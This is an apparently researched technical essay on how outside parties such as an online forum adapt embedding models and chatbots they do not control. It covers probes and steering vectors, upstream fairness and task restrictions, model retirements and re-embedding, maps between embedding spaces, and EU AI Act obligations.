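A probe for a value such as respect may use numbers unrelated to that value because they help it cancel noise. Suppose the first number in an activation is r + f, where r is +1 for respect or −1 for mockery and f is the formality of the writing, and the second number is f alone. The best probe has weights (1, −1), since (r + f) − f = r, and it classifies every post correctly. Now add (1, −1) to the activation of a mocking post. The probe's readout rises from −1 to +1, as if the post had become respectful. But a real change from mockery to respect at the same level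 of formality would add (2, 0). Adding the probe's direction raises the first number by only half that amount and lowers the second, which should have stayed the same.

CAA would find (2, 0) here if formality is balanced between the two groups. Even then, adding it may not change the model's output. For a small push δ, the change in any output score is approximately g · δ, where the gradient g is the score's sensitivity to each number in the activation. If g is (0, 3), the score depends only on the second number, so adding (2, 0) doesn't change the score. A chatbot might use one set of directions to represent that a post it has read is mocking, and another to control the tone of its own reply. A probe trained on the forum's labeled posts would find the first set, which is a reason to build the steering vector from pairs of replies instead.

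Probing is also easier than steering, because a probe only has to put each activation on the correct side of a boundary, whereas a steering vector has to move many different activations by a suitable amount in a suitable direction. Braun found that linear classifiers separated desired from undesired activations almost completely, even for behaviors for which steering worked poorly. But Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used for training. With 4,096 numbers per activation, the classifiers could have achieved it by memorizing the labels.

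A linear probe's readout keeps rising in proportion to the steering strength λ, but the model's behavior follows only up to a point. In the experiments on Schwartz's values, CAA's accuracy on Qwen peaked at a multiplier of about 15 to 20 and then declined. Strong enough steering produces activations unlike any the later layers received in training.

An outside party should therefore choose the layer and strength by checking the model's outputs. Abootorabi and colleagues chose the layer where the two kinds of activation were easiest to separate, which may not be the layer where steering works best. The forum could have the chatbot answer a few hundred new posts with no steering, with a prompt and with the vector, and ask moderators to compare the replies without knowing how each was produced. Some of those posts should contain factual errors, to check whether the steered chatbot still corrects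 them.

As a control, Yang and colleagues build a vector from the same examples after randomly assigning them to the two groups. The forum could do the same. If this random vector changes the tone of the replies as much as the original vector of the same length, the effect comes from disturbing the model and has little to do with respect.

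## How the provider's design choices limit outside parties

A steering vector can only use directions that the model's training produced. Heads, reward models and erasers depend on the provider's representations in the same way. By the time an outside party sees the model, the provider has therefore already determined much of what these methods can do.

Hopkins and colleagues describe this dependence with a graph. A function produces each component, such as a dataset or a model, from the components upstream of it. The organization in charge of the component can choose that function from a permitted set. In these terms, control is dispersed if organizations within a given number of steps upstream could make a change that no permitted choice downstream would reverse.

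The forum can choose the head, but not the encoder that produces the head's input. If an update made the encoder ignore word order, as potion does, no head could recover the distinctions that depend on word order.

Whether an outside party can reverse a provider's change depends on what that party may alter. On the chest X-rays, LEACE reduced the performance of a linear head far more than that of a neural network, so the same change could seriously harm a hospital limited to a linear head but only slightly affect one that can train a neural network. A forum that can add a second encoder's output has still more ways to recover.

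The definition requires only that an irreversible change be possible. A provider could always return the same vector for every post, so nearly everyone who builds on a frozen encoder meets the definition. Knowing how much ordinary design choices restrict these people is more useful.

### How an upstream constraint affects a head

Hopkins and colleagues analyze a provider that trains its model to ignore some attribute. They treat adaptation as fitting a new linear function on the provider's embeddings, as the forum does when it trains a linear head.

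Suppose the forum wants a head that detects sarcasm and ignores dialect, but the provider trained its encoder together with a classifier that had to ignore sarcasm. Without that constraint, one number in the embedding would rise by 0.5 with each unit of sarcasm, and by 0.3 if the post is in dialect. The forum would give this number a weight of 2 to make its score rise by 1 per unit of sarcasm, and dialect would then shift the score by 0.6. If the constraint cuts the number's response to sarcasm to 0.1 but leaves its response to dialect unchanged, the forum needs a weight of 10, and dialect shifts the score by 3.

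The theorem puts this conflict in general form:

(ε_v / ε_p) · C ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v · C′

Here ε_p is the most that the provider's output may respond to sarcasm, ε_v is how strongly the forum's head responds to it, η_v is the most that the forum lets its head respond to dialect, and ‖r‖ is the norm of the head's weight vector. The head needs large weights to bring back an attribute that the provider suppressed, but small weights to stay insensitive to another attribute. The forum can therefore undo the provider's constraint, but it may have to give up some of its own goal.

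The conflict isn't inevitable, because C and C′ depend on the directions of the weights as well as on the embeddings. If a second number in the embedding responds only to dialect, also by 0.3, the forum can give it a weight of −10 and cancel the unwanted shift. Embeddings with thousands of numbers probably allow many such corrections, though large weights that cancel each other also amplify noise, and 2,000 labels may not be enough to find the right weights. The provider might also have met its constraint by choosing final-layer weights that ignore sarcasm and leaving the embeddings unchanged, in which case the forum loses nothing.

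### Fairness constraints on bird photographs

To measure the effect in practice, Hopkins and colleagues trained over 10,000 image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds while ignoring the background. Water birds against water made up 40% of the images, and the other three combinations of bird and background made up 20% each.

They used three definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires a classifier to label the same share of each group as positive. Equalized false positive rates require it to mislabel negatives as positives equally often in each group, and equalized odds also require equal false negative rates. With these images, a perfect classifier would violate demographic parity, since 67% of the images with water backgrounds show water birds but only 50% of those with land backgrounds do. Satisfying demographic parity exactly lowers accuracy by at least 6.7 points, whoever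 trains the model.

The researchers trained the upstream model, a ResNet18 network, with a penalty for unfairness whose strength they varied from 0 to 25.6. They then froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on new images, with a separate unfairness penalty varied over the same range. They repeated the upstream training with 20 random seeds.

For every constraint on the upstream model, some retrained final layers reversed its effect on fairness. But as the upstream penalty grew stronger, the best combinations of accuracy and fairness got worse. A downstream developer could recover one property at a time, but not the combinations that a less constrained upstream model allowed. The type of fairness chosen upstream also affected these combinations more than the type chosen downstream, and choosing the same type at both stages gave no consistent advantage. Hopkins and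 colleagues plot these results but give no single figure for the decline, so its typical size is hard to state.

Both stages used the same task and the same kind of images. This isolates the effect well, but it also makes the experiment unlike most uses of a general-purpose encoder, where the provider doesn't know about the forum's task. The researchers expect other design choices to have similar consequences, including the choice to impose no constraint, but they tested only fairness penalties. The biases that reward models inherit are some evidence for this expectation.

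### What a useful representation must reveal

Some providers would like to limit their customers by releasing embeddings that serve only one purpose. Computer security has a similar rule called least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs for its job. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that, under realistic conditions, no useful representation can follow this rule.

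Anyone who learns the answer to a task also learns whatever that answer implies. In their face photographs, for instance, the label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with "male", so predicting one reveals something about the other. They therefore count only what the representation reveals to someone who already knows the answer. Their measure is the accuracy of the best guess about an attribute from the representation and the answer together, divided by the accuracy of the best guess from the answer alone.

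Suppose the moderators hold back half of all posts, and the best head predicts their verdicts with 80% accuracy. The embedding then improves on guessing by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. By the theorem, it also improves the best guess of some attribute by a factor of at least 1.6, even for someone who already knows the verdict.

The proof assumes that every answer has some chance of being correct for every input, which is reasonable for subjective judgments such as the moderators'. To see why this matters, suppose the forum receives only two posts, one sharp and one mild, equally often. The moderators hold back the sharp one 80% of the time and the mild one 20% of the time. Someone who knows only the verdict can guess the post with 80% accuracy, and an embedding that distinguishes the posts raises this to 100%. If the moderators always held back the sharp post and never the mild one, anyone who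 knew the verdict would also know the post, and the embedding would add nothing.

The gain from learning which post it was is only a factor of 1.25. An attribute with a gain of 1.6 exists, but it is artificial, such as a random tag whose possible values depend on the post and the verdict. The theorem guarantees that some information leaks, but that information may not interest anyone.

In experiments, however, the leaked attributes were meaningful. Stadler and colleagues used 13,143 face photographs and trained a separate network for each of 12 attributes. They gave an attacker each network's final-layer representations and the true answers for its task. For every task, the attacker's gain on at least one other attribute was larger than the network's gain on its own task. A smile-recognition network's representations, for example, revealed whether the person was white. Training each network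 to hide the attribute it leaked most reduced that leak but increased the leakage of another attribute.

A provider therefore can't sell embeddings that are useful only for judging posts, unless the answer is certain from the input, such as whether a post contains a link. In that case, it could simply release the answer. This gives the forum little reassurance, because the other information that a spam-detecting embedding must reveal could be the post's topic or length, and not whether it contains mockery. A provider also has a much better chance of hiding one particular attribute than of hiding all of them.

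### Representations that promise fairness to every user

A provider might instead promise that any head built on its embeddings will treat two groups alike. Zemel and colleagues proposed this in 2013, and it would spare outside parties a lot of work. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, give one of the strongest versions. The provider chooses the largest gap it will accept between the groups' rates of positive decisions, and how confident it wants to be. The method then works as follows:

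1. Split the data into two parts, and use one to train an encoder that should meet the limit.
2. On the same part, train an adversary to predict each person's group from the embeddings.
3. On the other part, measure how differently the adversary's predictions treat the two groups, and compute a cautious upper estimate of the gap.
4. Release the encoder if that estimate is within the limit. Otherwise report "No Solution Found".

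The adversary represents every possible head. When the prediction and the group are both binary, the difference between groups in the rate of positive decisions equals the absolute value of their covariance divided by the variance of the group. The head whose output covaries most strongly with group membership therefore produces the largest gap. In tests on three datasets, six earlier methods either broke the chosen limit at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately. The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which training can only approximate.

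Such a promise also limits what an outside party can do. Suppose 30% of posts in one dialect are really disrespectful and 10% in the other, the dialects are equally common, and the provider guarantees that the rates at which any head flags posts in the two dialects will differ by at most 10 points. Any head must then misjudge at least 5% of all posts, however many labels the forum collects. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) instead bounds the difference in error rates for any replacement head of a specified kind, but the bound loosens as the permitted heads become larger by a mathematical measure.

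### Why the promise fails for new populations and tasks

Luo and colleagues' guarantee covers people drawn from the same population as the provider's data. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no guarantee of demographic parity can hold for every population unless the embeddings are useless.

Any head that doesn't give everyone the same answer must accept some members of one group and reject some members of the other. In a population made up of just those people, it accepts all of one group and none of the other. For example, if a bank uses a head that approves everyone with an income above some level, approval rates may be equal across a whole country but completely unequal at a branch that attracts rich applicants from one group and poor applicants from the other.

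Real populations are rarely that extreme, but they do vary. Lechner and colleagues imagine a designer whose data include 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. Their formal definition depends on the mix of people within each group, not on group size by itself, and the designer can't know who will apply. They argue that earlier methods seemed to succeed because the designers had access to the population used to measure fairness.

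A second theorem keeps the population fixed and varies the task. If a representation allows perfect accuracy on two different tasks, and the true rate of positive cases differs between the groups for at least one of them, someone can build a head on it that violates equalized odds. Suppose half the posts in each dialect are respectful, while 80% of posts in dialect A and 20% in dialect B are about housing, whether or not they are respectful. An operator who used a perfect housing detector to decide which posts count as respectful would approve 80% of the respectful posts in dialect A and 20% of those in dialect B.

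The theorem mainly limits what a provider can promise about customers who deliberately cause harm. A forum that trained a perfect head for respect would make no mistakes in either dialect, so it would satisfy equalized odds. A well-meaning forum can still reach a fair result, but it has to test its head on its own members.

Additional inputs can also defeat a guarantee. Lechner and colleagues prove that two sets of features can each be perfectly safe alone but allow the worst possible unfairness when combined. For example, the embedding might contain one random bit and the thread's records another, with the two bits matching if and only if the post is in dialect A. Neither bit alone gives any information about dialect, but together they always identify it.

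A provider could instead report that its model passed a list of fairness tests. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite list is enough, because if the two groups' data differ at all, some test outside the list will detect the difference. They also prove a general form of the conflict behind task-conditional erasure. If the groups' outcome rates differ, features that hide the group both overall and within each outcome have no predictive value.

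These results concern exact fairness. Features that hide the group only partly can keep some predictive value, and Smola and Smola work out the best possible tradeoff between hiding the group and keeping predictive value. The more the groups' outcome rates differ, the more fairness a provider must give up for the same predictive value. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees for several definitions of fairness at once, and these become exact only when the rates are equal.

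### Preparing data for a known task

A guarantee is easier to meet when it covers only one task. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) considers a distributor that knows what its customers want to predict but not which kind of model they will use. The paper shows that predictions can't depend on a person's group more strongly than the data used to make them does. Making all the data independent of the group is therefore stricter than necessary, and it can destroy information that the task needs.

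The method trains one neural network to alter each record within a set limit and a second to make the prediction from the altered records. It penalizes only the dependence between that prediction and the group. The gain in fairness carries over to a customer's model if the distributor's prediction network is flexible enough to imitate that model, small changes in the input produce only small changes in the prediction, and the original gain is large enough to cover the differences between the two models.

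The researchers tested five kinds of model on three American datasets on income, employment and public health insurance. The method generally balanced accuracy and fairness slightly better than four earlier ones. Results varied more across models when the set included boosted decision trees, which break the condition about small changes. Improving fairness still reduced accuracy. On the insurance data, a neural network's AUROC was 0.725 with the original records. With altered records, it fell from 0.715 to 0.658 as the researchers allowed larger alterations.

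They can also let the distributor alter the labels, and they recommend this for tasks that are hard to predict. A forum might object, because it expresses its own standard through the labels.

The approach requires labeled examples of the task. A provider could use it to prepare embeddings for toxicity, since many customers want roughly the same thing. For a forum rule that permits swearing but forbids polite mockery, the provider would need the forum's own moderation decisions. The forum could instead run the method itself, and would then make the design choices without the provider.

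### Encoders that resist chosen tasks

Providers can also restrict their customers on purpose. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents EncoderLock, which changes an image encoder so that heads trained for a prohibited task perform badly. It adjusts weights that matter for the prohibited images but little for the authorized ones. It then trains new heads on the altered encoder, adjusts the weights to make those heads perform badly too, and repeats the process. In tests on handwritten and printed digits, EncoderLock changed less than 0.08% of the weights on average.

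A provider can change an encoder so that new heads work poorly on prohibited images but still work well on authorized ones. In one test, the encoder was trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Before the change, a new head classified digits from another collection, USPS, with 96.35% accuracy. Afterwards, accuracy on USPS was 8.47%, slightly worse than guessing, while accuracy on MNIST fell only from 99.53% to 99.32%. The method worked less well when the authorized and prohibited images were similar. For one similar pair, accuracy on the prohibited digits fell from 90.40% to only 41.42%.

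In a more realistic test, the prohibited task was classifying military vehicles. Depending on the case, the provider started with labeled pictures of the vehicles, unlabeled pictures, or only a description. When the provider had only a description, a language model wrote and refined prompts for an image generator, and the encoder learned from the resulting pictures.

| What the provider had | Accuracy on military vehicles | Accuracy on authorized images |
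|---|---|---|
| No restriction applied | 60.55% | 96.59% |
| Labeled pictures | 11.48% | 94.17% |
| Unlabeled pictures | 18.34% | 93.43% |
| A description only | 23.69% | 92.86% |

Ding and colleagues also tried three tasks that the provider had neither authorized nor prohibited. Heads for ordinary vehicles and for animals lost little accuracy, but heads for types of weapon lost much more. The altered encoder apparently responded less to gun barrels, which help to identify both tanks and rifles. A museum that wanted to sort photographs of historic firearms would therefore get less accurate results because of a restriction aimed at a different task.

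EncoderLock is consistent with Stadler and colleagues' result, because it blocks a task that the provider has named in advance and leaves many others open. Its tests covered only images and attackers with small labeled samples, such as 10% of the prohibited data, so an attacker with more labels might do better. If the weights are open, an outside party could also try to retrain the encoder, which the study doesn't cover. Customers can also switch to another provider.

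Outside parties may never learn that a provider has made such a change. Hopkins and colleagues warn of "hidden interactions" between upstream components that downstream organizations can't see. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) adds that existing ways of tracing a model's origins rely heavily on manual curation or incomplete documentation. Hidden behavior planted in an encoder can also carry over to the heads built on it.

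The forum can at least look for the effects of a provider's design choices by comparing heads trained on two providers' embeddings, as it could with reward models. If one head does much worse on, say, political sarcasm, the forum has found a weakness in that encoder for its purposes. The comparison wouldn't show whether the provider intended the weakness.

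## What happens when the provider changes or withdraws the model

If a provider retrains its encoder, the same post gets a different embedding, and the tools the forum fitted to the old embeddings may fail. If the provider retires the encoder, the forum can't embed new posts, so its filter stops working even though the forum still has its labels and head.

### Why an old head fails on a new encoder

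A head can fail even when the new encoder agrees with the old one about every similarity. Suppose the forum's head has weights (1, 0) and the old encoder places a post at (0.9, 0.1), for a score of 0.9. The new encoder produces the same arrangement of posts turned by 90 degrees, so that every vector (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The post moves to (−0.1, 0.9), and the old head scores it −0.1. Rotating the head as well, to (0, 1), restores the score of 0.9. The same holds for any rotation R, because

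(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

Search among the new vectors works as before, since a rotation changes no lengths or angles. Only tools fitted to the old coordinates break.

Ordinary retraining can break a head trained on the old embeddings. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) point out that the losses used to train encoders usually depend only on distances or inner products between embeddings. Rotating the whole space therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so two training runs can end up in different orientations. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the old head may be nearly orthogonal to the direction it now needs.

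### Retirements since 2024

OpenAI, Google and Cohere have all retired embedding models in the past three years. The dates below come from the companies' own notices.

| Embedding model | Notice published | Shutdown date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first generation | July 6, 2023 | January 4, 2024 | Six months |
| Google embedding-001 | July 14, 2025 | August 14, 2025 | One month |
| Google text-embedding-004 | July 14, 2025 | January 14, 2026 | Six months |
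| Cohere Embed v2.0 (three models) | Not stated | April 4, 2026 | Not stated |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | April 2026, by mistake | None | None |

Google may have kept its two models running past the dates in Choi's announcement. In *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*, a thread on Google's developer forum from about February 2026, a customer reports that both had worked until a few days earlier. Google replies that the old models were free, used an old architecture and could not scale with the service. Another customer complains about having to recompute all embeddings whenever a model is withdrawn.

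In April 2026, OpenAI emailed customers a long list of models it would shut down, including text-embedding-3-small, then wrote again to say it had listed the embedding model by mistake. Before the correction, a developer asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights in the forum thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, because switching would mean re-embedding an entire history. As of August 2026, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns contained no embedding models.

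Cohere's customers could lose a trained classifier as well as an encoder. The company's *Deprecations* page records that in January 2025 it stopped offering its classification service on standard embedding models and suggested fine-tuned ones instead. In September 2025 it retired fine-tuning too, and customers could no longer use the models they had already fine-tuned. Anyone who followed the January advice had a working classifier for less than eight months. A provider can't withdraw a classifier head that the forum keeps on its own computer, although the head still needs an encoder.

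Some changes come with no notice. In the thread *Embedding Model Outage*, users reported that text-embedding-3-small had begun returning 384 zeros instead of its usual 1,536 numbers. A head that expects 1,536 numbers would probably crash, and somebody would notice. Zeros in a vector of the right length would be worse, because the weighted sum would be 0 and the head would give every post the same score, its intercept.

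### Retraining on kept labels

If the forum has kept its posts and labels, the simplest repair is to embed the posts again and train a new head. Embedding the 2,000 labeled posts would again cost a few cents. At the $0.15 per million tokens that Google charged for its replacement model, embedding a searchable archive of a million 200-token posts would cost $30.

The moderators' time is likely to cost more than the computing. The forum has to choose a new threshold, refit any eraser and repeat its tests for shortcuts, since all of these used the old vectors. The new head may also generalize differently from the same labels, because the similarity between posts now depends on the new encoder. Two heads that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of posts. The forum should run both heads on recent posts before the provider shuts down the old encoder, and ask moderators to judge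 the posts where the heads disagree.

Retraining is harder for an organization that stored embeddings but deleted the texts, perhaps for privacy. Very large archives are also slow to re-embed. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, estimates that re-embedding a billion items would take three to six weeks on one high-end graphics processor.

### Maps between embedding spaces

The alternative is to fit a map that turns new vectors into approximations of the old ones. The forum could then keep its old head and its stored vectors. A standard method, called orthogonal Procrustes, finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings the two sets of vectors closest together:

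1. Embed the same sample of texts with both encoders.
2. Multiply the two tables of vectors to get a matrix that records how each number in one embedding varies with each number in the other.
3. Factor that matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, a step known as singular value decomposition.
4. Leave out the stretch and combine the two rotations.

The sample needs no labels. Maystre and colleagues found that about 10,000 texts were enough for the encoders they tested, and the forum could embed that many for about 30 cents. If the embeddings differ in length, the researchers add zeros to the shorter ones.

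For a linear head, the map amounts to a change of weights. If the matrix M turns a new vector x into an old one, then

w · (Mx) = (Mᵀw) · x

so the old head applied after the map is just another linear head on the new embeddings, with weights Mᵀw. It can't beat the best linear head that the new embeddings allow. A map is therefore most useful when the forum has few labels or has lost them.

Maystre and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart two encoders' embeddings can be after the best rotation, based on how closely their similarity scores agree. Suppose each embedding has length 1 and D numbers, and the two encoders' similarity scores differ by δ (the root-mean-square difference). The average squared distance between matching vectors is then at most √(2D) · δ. With D = 768 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.39, which corresponds to an average cosine of at least 0.80. With δ = 0.05, the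 limit is 1.96, which guarantees very little because vectors at right angles have a squared distance of 2. The distances measured between seven text encoders were well below the limit.

Their test on films comes closest to the forum's problem. They trained logistic heads to recognize 19 genres from one version of a recommender's embeddings, then applied the heads to versions retrained on later months. Aligning the versions with a rotation preserved the heads' performance better than using an unrestricted linear map. Three methods that change how the provider trains the embeddings did better still, and even beat heads retrained on the new version. Providers can also rotate each retrained space back to a fixed reference version before anyone uses it, as Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025) describe in *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*. A customer can only ask the provider to do this.

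### How much a map loses in search

Vejendla measured how much worse search gets when an operator upgrades the encoder for queries but leaves a million stored vectors unchanged. A score of 1 in the table means the search finds the new encoder's ten nearest neighbors as often as it would after re-embedding everything.

| Upgrade and data | No map | Rotation | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
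| MiniLM to MPNet, news | 0.652 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| MiniLM to MPNet, encyclopedia entries | 0.589 | 0.968 | 0.990 |
| MiniLM to MPNet, emotional texts | 0.723 | 0.953 | 0.984 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, images | 0.635 | 0.942 | 0.978 |
| GloVe to MPNet, news | 0.213 | 0.587 | 0.715 |

In the last row, the starting embeddings come from a much older method that averages word vectors, and even the neural network loses 28.5% of the results. With a loss that large, it is probably time for an operator to re-embed.

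The other rows may be too optimistic. The stored vectors still come from the old encoder, so a mapped query can score 0.99 only if both encoders already place nearly the same texts close together. The scores without a map are also surprisingly high, since Maystre and colleagues found that searching one encoder's vectors with another's queries failed almost completely until they aligned the two. The claim that a map cuts computation more than a hundredfold is uncertain because Vejendla gives two estimates for re-embedding a million texts, about 100 GPU-hours and 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour.

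### What a map cannot restore

Search can work well on mapped vectors even when the map has lost a value. A value may take up only a few percent of an embedding's variance, as sentiment does. Suppose respect accounts for 4% of the squared length of each old vector, and a map reproduces everything else perfectly but sets that part to zero. The mapped vectors would still have a cosine of 0.98 with the true ones, yet the old head would get no information about respect. Fitting by squared error penalizes the loss of such a small part only slightly, so the forum has to test the old head on mapped vectors of labeled posts.

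A map from the new embedding space to the old one cannot recover information that the new encoder dropped, because its only input is the new vectors. Similarly, if the forum converts its stored vectors to the new space, they will still lack any information that only the new encoder captures.

A single rotation also assumes that the change was the same across the embedding space. Vejendla found that the remaining errors often involved rare names or texts on the border between two topics. On a local forum, one such name could be a councilor's nickname that members use as an insult. In a test where half the categories changed simply and half in a complicated way, a single neural network scored 0.85, while two specialized networks averaged 0.94. Vejendla did not test converting embeddings from a third encoder to a second and then to a first, a process in which errors could accumulate.

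Finally, training a supervised map requires old and new vectors for the same texts. Once a provider has shut down the old encoder, the forum can't create old vectors for new texts. But if the forum has stored some posts with their old vectors, it can still make pairs by running those posts through the new encoder.

### Carrying steering vectors to another model

A steering vector fails on a different model for the same reason a head does. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer vectors for 11 concepts, including happiness and fairness, between Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran the same texts through two models, used least squares to fit a matrix mapping one model's activations to the other's, and multiplied the steering vector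 by that matrix.

Without a map, vectors exchanged between the two Llama models did worse than no steering in 10 of 14 tests. In the other four, the model chose the desired answer out of two about half the time, as it would by chance.

On a scale from 0 to 10 for happiness, Llama 2's replies scored 5.56 without steering, 8.52 with the model's own vector and 9.16 with a vector mapped from Qwen2. However, the researchers had fitted the map on the same happiness texts that produced the vector, so this test shows little about transfer. If there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation, least squares can fit every text exactly. A mapped vector that is an average of differences is then identical to the one Llama 2 would have produced from those texts.

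When the map was fitted on texts about a different concept, which is a fairer test, Llama 2's happiness score rose only to 6.34. Across all concepts, Huang and colleagues report that mapped vectors failed to beat no steering in 4 of 216 cases when the map was fitted on the same concept and in 17 of 216 when it was fitted on an unrelated one. Their published results, however, list 108 combinations for each kind of map, and the mapped vector did worse than no steering in 10 of the same-concept combinations and 22 of the unrelated ones. In all 10 same-concept failures, the target model's own vector had failed too, so the map probably did not cause them.

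A forum that has kept its pairs of respectful and mocking replies has little need for any of this, because it can run the pairs through the new model and compute a new vector directly.

### Precautions and their costs

The forum can prepare for most of these problems cheaply. The estimates below assume posts of 200 tokens, embeddings of 3,072 numbers and OpenAI's price of $0.13 per million tokens.

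| Precaution | What it helps with | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep posts, labels and old vectors | Retraining, or fitting a map later | 13 gigabytes per million posts, plus the work of protecting members' data |
| Embed 400 fixed test posts every day | Outages and unannounced changes | $4 a year |
| Maintain a head on a second encoder | Sudden loss of the first | A second embedding bill and a second round of testing |
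| Run downloadable weights | Retirements and unannounced changes | Suitable hardware and someone to maintain it |

The forum's daily test should compare each new vector with a stored copy as well as check the head's accuracy, because accuracy alone could miss a change that affects only a few kinds of post. If the encoder hasn't changed, the cosine similarity between the two vectors should be 1, apart from small rounding differences.

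Keeping the posts may conflict with members' wishes. If a member asks the forum to delete a post, the forum should probably delete its vector too, since embeddings can reveal a lot about a text. Labels for deleted posts are of little use once the model changes, so the moderators may need to write or license a small permanent set of examples.

Running downloadable weights gives the most protection, but the encoder won't have learned about next year's politicians or insults, and new labels can only partly make up for that. A forum without suitable hardware could use a commercial API and test an open encoder every few months, so it would know how much accuracy it would lose by switching if the API closed.

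### What providers owe their customers

On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It also says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. Cohere promises to notify affected customers but gives no minimum period. Neither promise covers the cost of re-embedding or retraining.

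Customers also need permission to use the vectors as they plan to. OpenAI's developer guide shows how to train a classifier on its embeddings, so the company evidently expects customers to do this. But the guide is not a contract, so the forum should read the current terms of service before it trains a classifier. It should be especially careful before fitting a map that converts another encoder's vectors into approximations of the provider's, since a provider could regard that as copying its model.

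The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give information to developers who build the models into their own systems. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists a model's intended tasks, its architecture and input and output formats, instructions for integrating it, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. Providers must keep this information up to date. The list does not require providers to keep a model running or to report which attributes its embeddings preserve.

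Whether the duty applies to embedding models is unsettled. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate language, images from text or video from text. An encoder that outputs only vectors fails the second condition, however large it is. The Commission's reason for that condition is that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

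But the condition is only an indication. A model that doesn't meet it still counts if, exceptionally, it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The guidelines exclude a model that only transcribes speech, and a provider could argue that an encoder similarly only turns inputs into vectors. A customer could reply that the same vectors support search, moderation, recommendation and medical classification. The customer could also cite a recital of the Act under which models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters, as several current encoders do, and were trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision.

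The provider's reading seems more likely to win for a pure embedding model, because the guidelines emphasize generating content so heavily. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects litigation over which models are general enough to qualify.

The Act much more clearly covers chatbots that generate text, but a forum that steers an open-source chatbot may still have no right to this documentation. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from the duty to supply it if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information and the model poses no systemic risk.

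Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline would apply to OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models, released in 2024, if the Act covers them.

Outside parties may have legal duties of their own. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications among high-risk uses, though recent amendments postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A company that builds a CV filter on someone else's embeddings could therefore be responsible for the filter while the encoder's provider owes it no documentation under the general-purpose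 rules. The company would be wise to negotiate a contract that requires this documentation and a minimum notice period before the provider changes or withdraws the model.
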